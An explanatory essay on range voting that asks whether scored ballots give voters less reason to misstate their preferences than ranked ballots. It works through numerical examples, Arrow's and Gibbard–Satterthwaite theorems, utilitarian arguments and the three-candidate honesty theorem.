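# Range voting: are scored ballots more honest than ranked ballots?

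## How range voting works and what an honest ballot is

Range voting elects a single winner. Each voter gives every candidate a number on a fixed scale, say 0 to 10. Officials add up the numbers, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Schools average grades in much the same way, and many sports do the same with judges' scores. Range voting is also called score voting, evaluative voting or utilitarian voting.

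Supporters of range voting claim that scores, unlike rankings, record how strongly people feel, and that scored ballots give voters less reason to lie than ranked ones. Critics answer that voters gain by pushing their scores to the ends of the scale, so a candid voter who gives a candidate a 6 has less influence than a calculating one who gives a 10. Much of this disagreement depends on what "honest" means, and people on both sides use the word in several senses.

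The scale varies. In *Range voting*, Smith (2000), the mathematician Warren D. Smith, a leading advocate of the method, lets voters use any number from −1 to +1. A reference entry with the same title, Smith (2013), uses whole numbers from 0 to 9 or from 0 to 99. *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020), reports on trial ballots at French polling stations in 2017 that used much shorter scales, some with only three steps.

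Rules for blanks also vary. Smith's entry describes a version in which voters may mark "no opinion" and the highest average wins. In the French trials, a blank counted as the lowest grade. Suppose ten voters score an obscure candidate at 9 and the other 990 leave the line blank. The candidate's average is 9 if officials count only the scores given, but 0.09 if they count blanks as zero.

Approval voting is range voting with only two scores, 0 and 1. A voter approves as many candidates as she likes, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. French villages elect their councils in roughly this way, by letting voters cross out the names they do not want.

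A ranked ballot puts the candidates in order. A ballot that ranks Arden over Bell over Cole doesn't show whether the voter thinks Bell is nearly as good as Arden or nearly as bad as Cole.

### One election, counted several ways

Four other counting rules come up again and again in the argument over range voting.

Under **plurality**, the ordinary voting system, each voter names one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority. Stairs (2024) notes in *What Counts as the Best Way to Count Votes?* that the result can misrepresent what voters prefer.

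**Instant-runoff voting** uses ranked ballots. Officials count first choices. If no candidate has a majority, they eliminate the one with the fewest votes, transfer each of those ballots to its next choice, and count again, repeating until someone has a majority.

**The Borda count** turns each ranking into points. With three candidates, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0, and the highest total wins.

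**Condorcet methods** use the rankings to compare every pair of candidates one-on-one. A candidate who beats each of the others is the Condorcet winner and is elected. Sometimes there is no such candidate, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Condorcet methods differ mainly in how they choose a winner in these cases.

Now suppose that 100 voters must choose among Arden, Bell and Cole, and that they rank them like this:

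| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Arden | Bell | Cole |
| 35 | Cole | Bell | Arden |
| 25 | Bell | Cole | Arden |

Under plurality Arden wins with 40 votes. Under instant-runoff voting Bell drops out with the fewest first choices, 25, those ballots pass to Cole, and Cole beats Arden 60 to 40. Under the Borda count Bell wins with 125 points, against 95 for Cole and 80 for Arden. Bell is also the Condorcet winner, beating Arden 60 to 40 and Cole 65 to 35.

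So one set of rankings yields three different winners. Borda and Condorcet agree here, but they can also pick different winners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* traces the debate over such cases to an eighteenth-century argument between the methods' French namesakes, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet.

With scores, the table of rankings is not enough to find a winner at all. Let every voter give 10 to her first choice and 0 to her last. The only thing left to settle is the score of the candidate in the middle, and everything hangs on it:

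| Bell's score from the 40 Arden voters | Bell's score from the 35 Cole voters | Cole's score from the 25 Bell voters | Arden | Bell | Cole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 400 | **700** | 450 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 400 | 325 | **550** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | **400** | 325 | 375 |

The rankings are the same in every row, yet each candidate wins once. The bottom row shows most clearly what range voting does differently. Sixty of the 100 voters would rather have Cole than Arden, and Arden wins anyway, because 25 of those sixty hardly care which of the two they get. An advocate looks at that row and sees the method working properly. A critic asks what happens when those 25 voters notice that a 10 for Cole would have cost them nothing and kept Arden out. (In fact a 3 would have been enough.)

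### Three meanings of "honest"

In the weakest sense, a ballot is honest if it is *honest about order*, meaning that it never places a candidate above one the voter likes better. Ties are allowed. Wolitzky (2009), in *Fully sincere voting*, calls a voting rule "pairwise sincere" when no voter ever has a reason to break this condition.

It is easy to be honest about order on a scored ballot, which only requires never scoring a candidate above one the voter likes more. There are 1,331 ways to give three candidates whole-number scores from 0 to 10. For a voter who likes Arden best, then Bell, then Cole, 286 of them are honest about order, including 10, 6, 0; 10, 10, 0; and 10, 0, 0. Even 5, 5, 5 counts, though it doesn't help any candidate beat another. On a ranked ballot without ties, only one of the six possible rankings is honest.

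A ballot is *honest about strength* if the gaps between its scores match how much the voter prefers one candidate to another. This is a much stricter standard than honesty about order. If she likes Bell only slightly less than Arden, a ballot of 10, 0, 0 is honest about order but badly dishonest about strength. The standard doesn't apply to ranked ballots, because they have no scores.

The last meaning applies to voting rules, not to individual ballots. A rule is *strategyproof* if no voter can ever gain by misreporting her preferences. The Center for Election Science's *Tactical Voting Basics* gives the example of the random ballot, in which officials draw one ballot and elect whoever it favours. A voter can do no better than to name her real favourite. The Center, which promotes approval voting, uses the example to show that strategyproofness is worth little by itself, because the random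 ballot is also a terrible way to run a democracy.

Approval voting shows how much these meanings differ. Wolitzky observes that with three candidates, a voter has no single best ballot. She should approve only her favourite if everyone else is backing her second choice, but her top two if everyone else is backing the candidate she likes least. Both ballots are honest about the order of her preferences, and Wolitzky is willing to call each the honest one in its own circumstances. But her best ballot depends on how others vote, so approval voting is not strategyproof.

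Much of the dispute over range voting comes from switching between these meanings of "honest", and advocates do this in their own writing. Smith ran simulated elections in which strategic voters gave every candidate either the highest or the lowest possible score. With four candidates, these voters scored a less-liked candidate above a better-liked one in only about one vote in 36, and with five candidates in about one in 15. Smith concluded that "strategic range voters are astoundingly honest!" That is true of the order of their scores. But elsewhere in the same paper, an honest voter is one who spaces her scores according to her real opinions, and strategic voters are hardly honest by that standard. *Why Range Voting is Better than Approval Voting*, an essay written to persuade reformers, uses the stricter standard and treats a voter who rates the leading candidates all 0s or 99s as "strategically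 dishonest".

Confusing honesty about the order of preferences with honesty about their strength leads to bad arguments on both sides. An advocate can show that range voting seldom makes people misstate their order, then treat the totals as a measure of how satisfied the public would be with each candidate, which requires honesty about strength. A critic can show that range voters gain by exaggerating and conclude that ranked ballots are more honest. But voters can't misstate strength on a ranked ballot only because the ballot doesn't record it, and ranked methods reward misreporting too. Some advocates limit their claims accordingly. IVN's *Honest Voters Had a Clear Preference in 2016* (2017), which favours approval and score voting, concedes that every method gives voters some incentive to be tactical when there are more than two candidates. It claims only that certain methods encourage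 certain kinds of honesty, such as honesty about one's favourite.

### The calibration problem

A voter who wants to report honestly how strongly she likes a candidate has to turn that liking into a number, even though it has no units. Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2017) call this the calibration problem in *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting*.

Economists write u(c), for "utility", to stand for how much a voter would like candidate c to win. Utility, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, has no single correct zero or unit. Converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit moves zero and changes the size of a degree, but it doesn't change which of two days is warmer, or whether the step from Monday to Tuesday was twice the step from Tuesday to Wednesday. Similarly, doubling all of a voter's utilities, or adding 30 to each, doesn't change the opinion they describe.

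A voter who prefers Arden to Bell and Bell to Cole has one honest ranking, whatever numbers she attaches to the candidates in that order, but she can have many honest scored ballots. Suppose her private numbers are 70 for Arden, 50 for Bell and 20 for Cole. The gaps are 20 and 30, a ratio of 2 to 3. On a scale of 0 to 10 in whole numbers, seven different ballots keep that ratio and so honestly report the relative strength of her preferences, including 10, 6, 0; 7, 5, 2; and 5, 3, 0.

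But they affect the result differently, because only the differences between scores can change who wins. Adding 3 points to every candidate helps nobody. The ballot 10, 6, 0 gives Arden ten more points than Cole, while the ballot 7, 5, 2 gives Arden five more. One of two honest voters with identical opinions can therefore have twice as much effect as the other.

The usual way out is to *normalise*: put the best candidate at the top of the scale, the worst at the bottom, and the rest in proportion. As a formula, with u_max and u_min for the voter's highest and lowest utilities among the candidates,

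v(c) = (u(c) − u_min) / (u_max − u_min)

For the voter above, Arden gets (70 − 20) / (70 − 20) = 1, Bell gets (50 − 20) / (70 − 20) = 0.6, and Cole gets 0. Multiplying by the top of the scale gives 10, 6, 0 on a scale of 0 to 10, and 5, 3, 0 on a scale of 0 to 5. On a scale of 0 to 3, Bell would get 1.8, which isn't an available score, so the voter would round it up to 2. Because the formula stretches every voter's opinions to the full scale, the zero and unit used to measure those opinions don't affect the scores.

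An approval ballot doesn't allow a score of 0.6, so the voter has to choose which candidates to approve. A common convention, which *Approval Voting* adopts, is that a sincere voter approves every candidate she rates above her average for the field. Our voter's ratings of 70, 50 and 20 average about 46.7, so she approves Arden and Bell. This is an odd use of "sincere", because the paper derives the convention from the ballot that best serves a voter's own interests when she has no idea which candidates are in a close race.

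Normalising also has drawbacks. One is that the scores depend on who else is standing. Suppose a fourth candidate, Drake, joins the race, and our voter puts Drake at −30. Her utilities now run from −30 to 70, and the formula gives Arden 10, Bell 8, Cole 5 and Drake 0. Her opinion of Arden and Cole has not changed, but her ballot now separates them by five points instead of ten. A candidate with no chance of winning can therefore affect the contest between two who could win.

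The formula also erases differences in how much voters care about the result. A voter with utilities of 52, 51 and 50 hardly cares who wins, while one with 100, 50 and 0 cares a great deal, yet both normalise to 10, 5, 0. Smith writes that honest voters using the stretched scale are sure to elect the candidate who is best for society if the gap between best and worst was originally the same size for every voter. Letting people report their utilities without any limit would preserve these differences, but a fixed scale is needed to limit the influence of dishonest voters, since even one could otherwise claim an enormous number and decide the election alone.

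Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon object that a voter who thinks all the candidates are bad may not want to give any of them top marks. They suggest a variant in which the voter imagines two extra candidates, one perfect and one terrible, and scores the real ones against those. If our voter puts the perfect candidate at 100 and the terrible one at 0, her ballot is 7, 5, 2. Adding Drake would no longer change these scores, although Drake, at −30, is worse than the terrible candidate she imagined. But she has less influence, because she separates Arden from Cole by half as much as the normalising voter does.

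This makes it hard to treat the normalised ballot as the honest baseline for judging exaggeration. Electowiki's *Score voting*, a page on a wiki about voting methods, notes that normalising is part of the best strategy, because a voter who leaves the ends of the scale unused gives up some of her voting power. Smith's reference entry advises a voter using the two-digit scale to give 99 to the best candidate and 0 to the worst, which is sensible advice for winning. A voter who follows it and then scores everyone else in proportion has been honest about the strength of her preferences, but has also taken the first step of a tactical voter. Experiments are needed to find out how real voters calibrate their scores.

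### The lower-bound argument

A tactical voter may go further and move the middle candidates to the ends of the scale as well. Bell's 6 becomes a 10 or a 0, producing an approval-style ballot, which is a range ballot that uses only the highest and lowest scores. Advocates reply that if everyone did this, range voting would elect the same candidate as approval voting. They argue that any voter who doesn't exaggerate this way adds information that an approval ballot would discard, so range voting can do no worse than approval voting.

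This report uses "lower-bound argument" for a case that advocates make in other words. *Why Range Voting is Better than Approval Voting* argues that range voting beats approval voting when voters are honest and equals it when they are strategic, so it is better for real electorates, which contain plenty of both. Supporters of approval voting raised the same equivalence as an objection, asking Smith why anyone should bother with the longer scale if rational voters will ignore the middle of it. He replied that some voters, perhaps 10 percent by his estimate, will be honest anyway and ought to have the chance.

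In both places, "honest" means honest about strength of preference. The comparison covers one electorate in which everybody is candid and another in which everybody exaggerates. It assumes that the result for a mixed electorate must fall between the two, and that assumption needs testing.

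## The case that scores record strength of preference

The lower-bound argument is worth testing only if intermediate scores contain information an election ought to use. Advocates think they do. In *The Case for Utilitarian Voting* (2005), the economist Claude Hillinger defends this view by comparing voting with measurement. Combining people's judgments requires measuring them first, and people normally measure each thing on a scale that doesn't depend on the other things being measured. It would be absurd to check which sticks in a pile are longer than a metre but let only one count as long, yet plurality voting treats candidates that way. Approval voting removes that restriction, and range voting also adds more marks to the scale.

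Hillinger points out that this kind of scoring is common outside elections. American survey researchers ask people to rate politicians on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100, and German pollsters use a scale from −5 to +5. A teacher with a class of thirty doesn't give the best pupil 30 points, the next 29 and so on down to 1, which is how the Borda count scores candidates. Hillinger says he can think of no argument for denying voters the same freedom. One argument is that a voter may gain a lot by exaggerating, while a person answering a survey gains little.

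### A mild majority and a badly hurt minority

Suppose a town of 100 voters is choosing a mayor. Arden wants to put the regional rubbish tip next to the district where 45 of them live, which would take a little off everybody else's taxes. Bell would leave things as they are. Cole wants to sell the water supply, and nobody can stand the idea. The voters normalise their ballots and are honest about strength:

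| Voters | Arden | Bell | Cole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 outside the district | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 45 inside the district | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | **595** | **890** | **0** |

Every ranked method described earlier elects Arden. With 55 first choices, Arden wins under plurality, instant-runoff and Condorcet methods, and also wins the Borda count by 155 points to 145. Range voting elects Bell by 295 points, because the 55 voters who prefer Arden do so by two points each, for a total of 110, while the 45 who prefer Bell do so by nine points each, for a total of 405.

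Range voting therefore breaks the *majority criterion*, the rule that a candidate ranked first by more than half the voters must win. Some theorists regard that as disqualifying. *Condorcet Voting* (Foley and Maskin, 2025) starts from the "majority will principle", that the choice of a majority should prevail, under which the tip goes ahead. Advocates of scoring think the principle gives the wrong result here because of the effect on the 45 people next to the tip.

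Their alternative comes from utilitarianism, the view that the best policy is the one that produces the greatest total of individual satisfaction. If each score is the voter's utility for that candidate, the candidate with the highest total is, more or less by definition, the one who satisfies the public most. Hillinger explicitly makes his argument conditional on scores being utilities.

Majority rule also has a utilitarian defence, but it needs a stronger assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, majority rule between two options gives the greatest total satisfaction when everyone has the same amount at stake. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed that when stakes differ, the best rule weights each vote in proportion to the voter's stake. In the town those weights are 2 and 9, which honest scores provide.

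Rankings can also fail to determine a winner. Suppose a third of the voters rank the candidates Arden, Bell, Cole; another third rank them Bell, Cole, Arden; and the rest rank them Cole, Arden, Bell. Each candidate has the same number of first, second and last places, so any ranked method that treats all voters equally and all candidates equally has to declare a three-way tie. Scores can break the tie. If all voters give their favourite a 10 and their last choice a 0, and the first group gives its second choice a 9 while the other two groups give theirs a 2, Bell averages 6.3 and the others 4. Smith (2001), in *Voting schemes based on candidate-orderings or discrete choices considered harmful*, constructs a family of three-candidate elections in which every method that uses only rankings has the same problem.

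### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Many voting theorists would reply that a satisfactory method is impossible anyway, because the economist Kenneth Arrow proved it in 1951. Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings into one collective ranking, and asked for five things:

- *Universal domain*: the rule must cope with any combination of individual rankings.
- *Ordering*: the collective ranking must cover every pair of candidates and contain no cycles.
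- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking must put x above y.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective order of x and y must depend only on how individuals order x and y, whatever they think of z.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no one person's preferences may prevail in every case.

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule that starts from rankings can meet all five conditions when there are three or more candidates. Range voting starts from scores, so the theorem does not cover it. Arrow accepted this point in a 2012 interview. Advocates published excerpts under the title *Nobelist Ken Arrow now endorses Score Voting*, quoting him as saying that a scoring system with "three or four classes" is "probably the best". His endorsement is more hedged than the title suggests, and in the same sentence he mentioned the problem of manipulation.

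Hillinger (2004), in *Utilitarian Collective Choice and Voting*, argues that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to voting, because every voting method except unanimity converts ballots into numbers and does arithmetic with them. This is a mistake, because whether the theorem applies depends on what voters write on their ballots. The Borda count adds up points, but it gets them from rankings, so the theorem applies to it in full.

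Amartya Sen, another economist, extended Arrow's framework by giving each person a number for every option, and found that the impossibility still holds if each person's zero and unit are arbitrary. Independence requires the collective order of x and y to depend only on voters' numbers for x and y. But changing a voter's zero and unit can turn any such pair into any other pair in the same order, so 70 and 50 could just as well be 10 and 0, or 51 and 50. The pair therefore gives no more information than a ranking of the two options.

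Arrow's impossibility result no longer holds if one person's gain of ten units of utility counts the same as another's, because adding up utilities then satisfies all of his conditions. This requires comparing strength of preference between people. Range voting imposes that comparison by rule, since a ten-point gap between two candidates has the same effect on every ballot.

### When a losing candidate drops out

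Range voting does satisfy independence once the ballots are in. Officials could cross out Cole's column in the town election and the other totals would stay the same. But suppose Cole withdraws before the vote, and the voters normalise again. The 55 now give Arden 10 and Bell 0, the 45 do the reverse, and Arden wins by 550 to 450. Cole's withdrawal changes who becomes mayor, even though Cole had no points. With two candidates and normalised ballots, range voting is the same as majority rule, and the ballots no longer record strength of preference.

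Arrow used a case like this to argue against adding utilities, and Hillinger reprints it. Two people each give x a score of 1, y 0.9 and z 0, and a third gives y 1, x 0.5 and z 0, so y wins by 2.8 to 2.5. If z, which everyone likes least, is removed and each person's scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, x wins by 2 to 1.

Hillinger replies that Arrow overlooked the possibility of an independent scale, and that a sincere voter would have a fixed value for each candidate, as a stick has a fixed length, whoever else was standing. But he concedes that in a two-way contest voters have "a strong incentive to utilize the entire scale". He says in one part of the paper that his method meets the independence condition and in the conclusion that it doesn't. Both statements can be defended, because the counting rule meets the condition but the way voters score candidates probably won't. Smith (2013),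 in *"Measurement theory" and its mis-application to attack Range Voting*, agrees that the winner can change if voters may rewrite their ballots after a candidate leaves, and argues that no form of graded voting avoids this.

If voters scored the real candidates against imaginary perfect and terrible ones, they would have the fixed scale Hillinger wants. But they would also give up influence in a two-way race, which is a lot to ask.

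### One voter's 7 and another voter's 7

The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who designed a rival system that uses verbal grades, reject the decree that makes scores comparable. They object in *Judge* that nobody has defined the numbers, so one voter's 71 may mean something entirely different from another's. They add that even a shared scale can have uneven steps. When patients rate pain from 0 to 10, for example, going from 2 to 3 may not be the same increase as going from 8 to 9, and without equal steps a sum of pain scores means nothing.

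Making the steps on a scale equal takes work. In the decathlon, a 100-metre time of 12 seconds earns 651 points, 11 seconds earns 861 and 10 seconds earns 1,096. The second improvement earns more points because it is harder to make. Denmark chose its passing grades of 2, 4, 7, 10 and 12 so that the spacing would fit the shares of students expected to get each one, which are 10, 25, 30, 25 and 10 percent. The scores on a ballot can't be spaced this way, because nobody knows how voters will spread their scores until they have voted.

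Smith answers that a vote doesn't have to measure anything. "Voting is an exercise of power, not a sentiment," he writes, and the counting rule determines what each score does. Two voters who give a candidate 5 have the same effect as one who gives 10 and one who gives 0. He also argues that words are no clearer than numbers. In a 1968 study of rating phrases, 25 students gave "slightly poor" an average rating of 8.48, while 25 housewives gave it 5.92.

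Smith answers the measurement objection by saying that scores don't have to stand for utilities, but Hillinger needs them to. Smith's answer is a good defence of range voting as a procedure, but it gives up much of the utilitarian argument. If a score has no meaning beyond its effect on the count, Bell's 890 points are only a total of instructions to the officials, not evidence that the town would be happier under Bell.

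Advocates can make the weaker claim that scores follow strength of preference closely enough to be useful. Generous and stingy markers will do little harm if both kinds are spread evenly among the candidates' supporters. In the town, the 45 would have to shrink the gap between their scores for Bell and Arden from nine points to two before Arden won, and ordinary differences in marking style are unlikely to do that. Such differences would be more likely to change the result in a close election, or in one where a whole camp marked more cautiously than its opponents.

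Hillinger has another reply, which seems stronger. Any decision short of unanimity leaves some people better off and others worse off, so whoever makes it has at least implicitly judged that the gains outweigh the losses. Majority rule also compares people, by treating every voter's stake as equal. In the town, that means giving a small tax cut the same weight as a rubbish tip next door. *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, by the philosopher Aki Lehtinen, also defends comparisons between people as legitimate in voting theory. None of this shows that scores make the comparison accurately, but it means both sides have to justify how they compare voters.

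### Whether strength should count at all

Other critics would oppose counting strength of preference even if ballots recorded it perfectly. In his blog post *Range voting*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2009) calls the method "a solution in search of a problem". He cares less about whether a voting system satisfies Arrow's conditions than about whether it delivers growth and civil liberties, builds legitimacy and removes truly bad politicians. He doubts that counting intensity would help with any of these. He adds that it could do harm in extreme situations, but gives no example.

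*Comparison of Three Voting Systems*, by the political scientist Steven Brams, gives an example in which five voters grade two candidates from 1 to 6. One voter gives A a 6 and B a 1, and the other four give A a 1 and B a 2. A wins by 10 to 9, although four of the five voters prefer B. If the scores are honest, the four think both candidates are dreadful and hardly care which one wins, so a utilitarian would accept the result. A critic would object that one voter with a strong preference overruled the other four. The result also depends on the four voters not stretching their scores to the full scale. If they had given B a 6 instead of a 2, B would have won by 25 to 10.

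Advocates have their own extreme case, in which 100 voters decide whether to seize the property of ten of them and share it out, with an even worse proposal also on the ballot. The 90 who would gain a little give seizure 10 and leaving things alone 9. The ten victims give seizure 0 and leaving things alone 10. Seizure wins under any method that meets the majority criterion, but under range voting it loses by 910 points to 900. But if just two of the 90 lower their 9 to a 0, the seizure goes ahead.

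Cowen's other complaint, that range voting would weaken political parties, is less well supported. His evidence comes from Ireland and Tasmania, which use the single transferable vote, a ranked system.

### Total satisfaction against a fair compromise

Anyone who does want to count strength also faces the problem that the greatest total isn't always the fairest result. For example, an electorate might contain three camps of equal size. Arden would rob two of them to enrich the third, and Bell and Cole would each do the same for a different camp. A win for any of these candidates is worth 90 to each voter in the favoured camp and 0 to everyone else. A fourth candidate, Drake, would rob all three camps and leave every voter with 1.

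Drake is the Condorcet winner because, against any rival, two of the three camps would rather have 1 than 0. But one voter from each camp would together get a total of 3 from Drake and 90 from any of the others. In this version, deciding by pairwise majorities looks foolish, and the utilitarian seems to be right.

If Drake steals less and leaves every voter with 29, the total is 87, still short of 90, so Drake still loses under honest scoring. But many people would now call Drake the decent compromise, because nobody is ruined and total satisfaction is only 3 lower.

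Hillinger imagines selfish delegates choosing a voting rule for future elections without knowing which side they will be on. Each delegate assumes that any of the future ballots is equally likely to be hers, so her expected satisfaction is the average score, and she chooses the rule that maximizes it. Such a delegate would reject Drake, because a one-in-three chance of 90 is worth 30 on average, which is more than 29. The argument works if the three camps take turns winning. It is much less persuasive if Arden's camp wins every time and the other two could have foreseen it. Hillinger says his derivation assumes that the members of a society have similar tastes and values, and a country with a permanent minority may not meet that condition.

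Totals can also be the same for outcomes that most people would judge very differently. Suppose ten people divide 100 coins, and each coin counts as one unit of satisfaction. An equal split totals 100, and so does a deal in which six of them take everything and leave four with nothing. Simulations that grade voting methods by total satisfaction would rate these two outcomes the same.

The usual reply is that a person's twentieth coin is worth less to her than her first. If satisfaction grows with the square root of the number of coins, for example, the equal split totals 31.6 and the six-person deal only 24.5. This reply works when the stakes are large compared with what people already have. When they are small, one more coin is worth about the same to almost everyone, and the equal split and the six-person deal again have nearly the same total.

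### How much honesty the argument needs

The utilitarian case can survive some of these objections if its supporters accept that total satisfaction is one aim among several, but it still needs voters whose scores are roughly honest about the strength of their preferences. *Criticisms of Range Voting* is a page written by advocates, and the only objections they accept as genuine concern strategic voters. Their main example is an election in which one side loses because it expresses mild opinions while the other expresses intense ones. They answer that both sides will exaggerate if one does, and that voters with mild preferences have little to complain about. But if both sides exaggerate, the scores no longer show which side had the milder preferences.

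Some voters can score dishonestly without changing the result. In the town election, Bell still wins by 602 points to 595 if 36 of Arden's 55 supporters lower Bell's score from 8 to 0. If 37 do, Arden wins and the town gets the tip.

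## The case that scored ballots give less reason to lie about order

The 37 voters who won the tip for Arden exaggerated, but they didn't lie about order. They gave Arden 10 and both Bell and Cole 0, so none of them scored a candidate above one they liked better. In a second argument based on ballots like these, advocates concede that range voters may gain by misstating how strongly they prefer a candidate, but claim that in a three-way race they never gain by misstating order. Voters with ranked ballots sometimes gain by misstating order.

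### Neither kind of ballot is strategyproof

Under the Borda count, a voter can gain by lying even when there are only three voters. *Strategic Manipulation in Elections* (Singh and de Raaij, 2026), a set of Harvard lecture notes, gives an example in which two voters rank four candidates b, a, c, d and a third ranks them a, b, c, d. Candidate b wins by 8 points to 7. If the third voter moves b to the bottom of her ballot, b falls to 6 points and a wins. Borda replied to this criticism that his rule was "intended for honest men."

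Other ranked methods have the same weakness. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers rules that pick a single winner from rankings without using chance. If at least three candidates can win under such a rule, then either one voter is a dictator, whose first choice always wins, or some voter in some election can get a better result by misreporting her ranking.

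Singh and de Raaij prove a version for rules that treat all candidates alike, and an example with three voters and three candidates shows how it works. Suppose lying never helps a voter. Then if A wins and voters change their ballots without raising anyone past A, A still wins. Also, if everyone ranks one candidate above another, the lower one can't win.

Let the three voters rank the candidates A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Somebody has to win, say A. Now the first voter switches to A, C, B and the second to C, A, B. Neither has lifted anyone past A, so A still wins. Next the second voter moves A to the bottom, which gives C, B, A. B can't win, because all three voters rank C above B. C can't win either, because then a voter who really felt C, A, B would have gained by lying. So A wins again. The third voter makes the same move, and for the same reasons A survives, although two of the three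 voters now rank A last. Nothing those two write from here on could lift anyone past A, so A wins whenever the first voter puts A on top. The rule treats all candidates alike, so the same must hold for B and C, and the first voter is a dictator. (If B or C had won at the start, the dictator would be the second or third voter.)

A range ballot isn't a ranking, so this theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Endriss points out in *Vote Manipulation in the Presence of Multiple Sincere Ballots* that the theorem also assumes each voter has exactly one honest ballot, whereas an approval voter with a given order of preference has several.

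Gibbard's own result, in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), was wider. It covers game forms, his term for any procedure without chance in which people's separate actions, whether rankings, scores or anything else, together determine the outcome. He proved that if three or more outcomes are possible and nobody is a dictator, then someone, with some set of preferences, has no single action that is best whatever the others do.

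Wolitzky's approval voter, whose best ballot depends on how others vote, is one example. With a longer scale, she may still need to give her second choice the bottom score in one close race and the top score in another, so range voting isn't strategyproof either.

But neither of those ballots (10, 0, 0 and 10, 10, 0 on a scale of 0 to 10) puts a candidate above one she likes better. Vlek (2009) explains in *Allan Gibbard*, a set of slides on the theorem, that a game form doesn't specify which action is honest. Gibbard's wider theorem therefore shows that a range voter must sometimes guess how others will vote, but it leaves open whether she must ever reverse her order of preference.

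### The three-candidate theorem

With three candidates, a range voter can never gain by scoring Alice above Bob while preferring Bob. The advocates' page *Range voting "Encourages honesty"* calls this the "Honesty Theorem."

First, giving your favourite the top score never hurts. Raising your favourite's score while leaving the others alone changes only your favourite's total, so either the winner stays the same or your favourite wins.

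Second, giving your least-liked candidate the lowest score never hurts you, because either the winner stays the same or that candidate loses to somebody you prefer.

Third, making both changes to any ballot that breaks the voter's order fixes the order, or at worst leaves a tie. Suppose a voter prefers Arden to Bell and Bell to Cole, but scores them 4, 9 and 2, which puts Bell above Arden. Raising Arden to 10 and lowering Cole to 0 changes the scores to 10, 9 and 0. The middle candidate's score must be between 0 and 10, so it can't be above the favorite's or below the least favorite's. Neither change can have made the result worse for the voter.

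The proof doesn't depend on what the other voters do or what you know about them, so it is stronger than advice to be honest when you have no polls. It does need a sensible way of breaking ties. Endriss imagines an official who settles a tie between your second and last choices in favour of the second, but elects your last choice whenever your favourite is also in the tie. Supporting your favourite could then elect your last choice instead of your second.

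Endriss also checked the approval version with a computer program. With three candidates, each can be in the lead, one vote behind or out of reach, which gives 19 situations that matter. The program compared all seven possible ballots in each situation and found no case where a ballot that breaks the voter's order did better than every ballot that keeps it.

Whether a voter has reason to lie about her order depends less on the number of candidates than on how many levels of liking she sorts them into. Brams and Peter Fishburn proved in *Approval Voting* (1978) that a voter who sorts any number of candidates into three levels, such as good, tolerable and bad, never needs to approve one candidate while rejecting another she likes more. The same argument works for range voting, because she can give every good candidate the top score and every bad one the bottom score, which leaves only candidates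 she likes equally.

On a ranked ballot without ties, by contrast, a voter has only one honest ranking, and any other ranking reverses at least one pair of candidates. So when the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees that someone can gain by misreporting, that misreport must reverse a pair.

### Voting against a favourite

Reformers are bothered most by reversals in which a voter has to place another candidate above her favorite. These are common under plurality voting. According to the advocates' page, polls showed that about 90 percent of the voters who thought Ralph Nader was the best candidate in the 2000 US presidential election voted for someone else.

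Many people expect instant-runoff voting to cure this, since a vote for a minor candidate transfers when that candidate drops out. It helps when the minor candidate really is minor, but it can fail when three candidates are close. Suppose 100 voters rank a candidate of the right, R, one of the left, L, and one in the middle, M:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
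| 42 | R | M | L |
| 30 | L | M | R |
| 15 | M | R | L |
| 13 | M | L | R |

M has the fewest first choices, 28, and drops out. Fifteen of M's ballots go to R and 13 to L, and R beats L by 57 to 43. This is the worst result for the 30 voters on the left. Now suppose five of them put M first:

| Count | R | L | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ballots, first count | 42 | 30 | 28 |
| Honest ballots, final count | **57** | 43 | out |
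| Five L voters put M first, first count | 42 | 25 | 33 |
| Five L voters put M first, final count | 42 | out | **58** |

L now drops out, L's remaining 25 ballots go to M, and M wins by 58 to 42. The five voters got their second choice instead of their last by demoting their favourite, though two of them doing so would have been enough. No ballot that kept L first could have achieved this, because L had too many first choices to be eliminated.

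Something similar happened in Alaska in 2022, according to *Is Approval Voting Strategyproof* by eigentaylor, a blogger who supports approval voting. More than 33,000 voters ranked the Republican Sarah Palin first and her fellow Republican Nick Begich second, and the Democrat Mary Peltola won. Fewer than 3,000 of those voters could have made Begich the winner by ranking him first.

Under range voting the left has a better option. Suppose the R and L camps both give M a 2, while M's supporters give M 10 and their second choice 4. R wins with 480 points, against 424 for M and 352 for L. If eight of the L voters raise M from 2 to 10, M reaches 488 and wins, and L keeps the top score on all thirty of its supporters' ballots. These eight have told a different sort of lie, by scoring M level with L when they prefer L, but they haven't had to vote against their favourite. The first step of the proof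 guarantees this for any number of candidates.

A defender of instant-runoff voting can reply that an incentive matters only if voters notice it. The five L voters needed to know that M was about to finish third and would beat R in the final. *Voter Coordination in Elections*, a study that favours approval voting, cites experiments in which instant-runoff voters mostly reported their true preferences because the system was too complicated to manipulate. It adds that the Condorcet winner may lose as a result, as M does when all 100 voters are honest. So the theorem compares opportunities to gain by reversing a preference, and doesn't predict how many voters will take them. But a voter who later learns that her honest ranking helped elect R can fairly complain about the rule.

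### Where the theorem stops

The proof doesn't work with four candidates. The favourite still belongs at the top and the least-liked at the bottom, but there are now two candidates in the middle, and the proof doesn't rule out a voter gaining by scoring those two in the wrong order.

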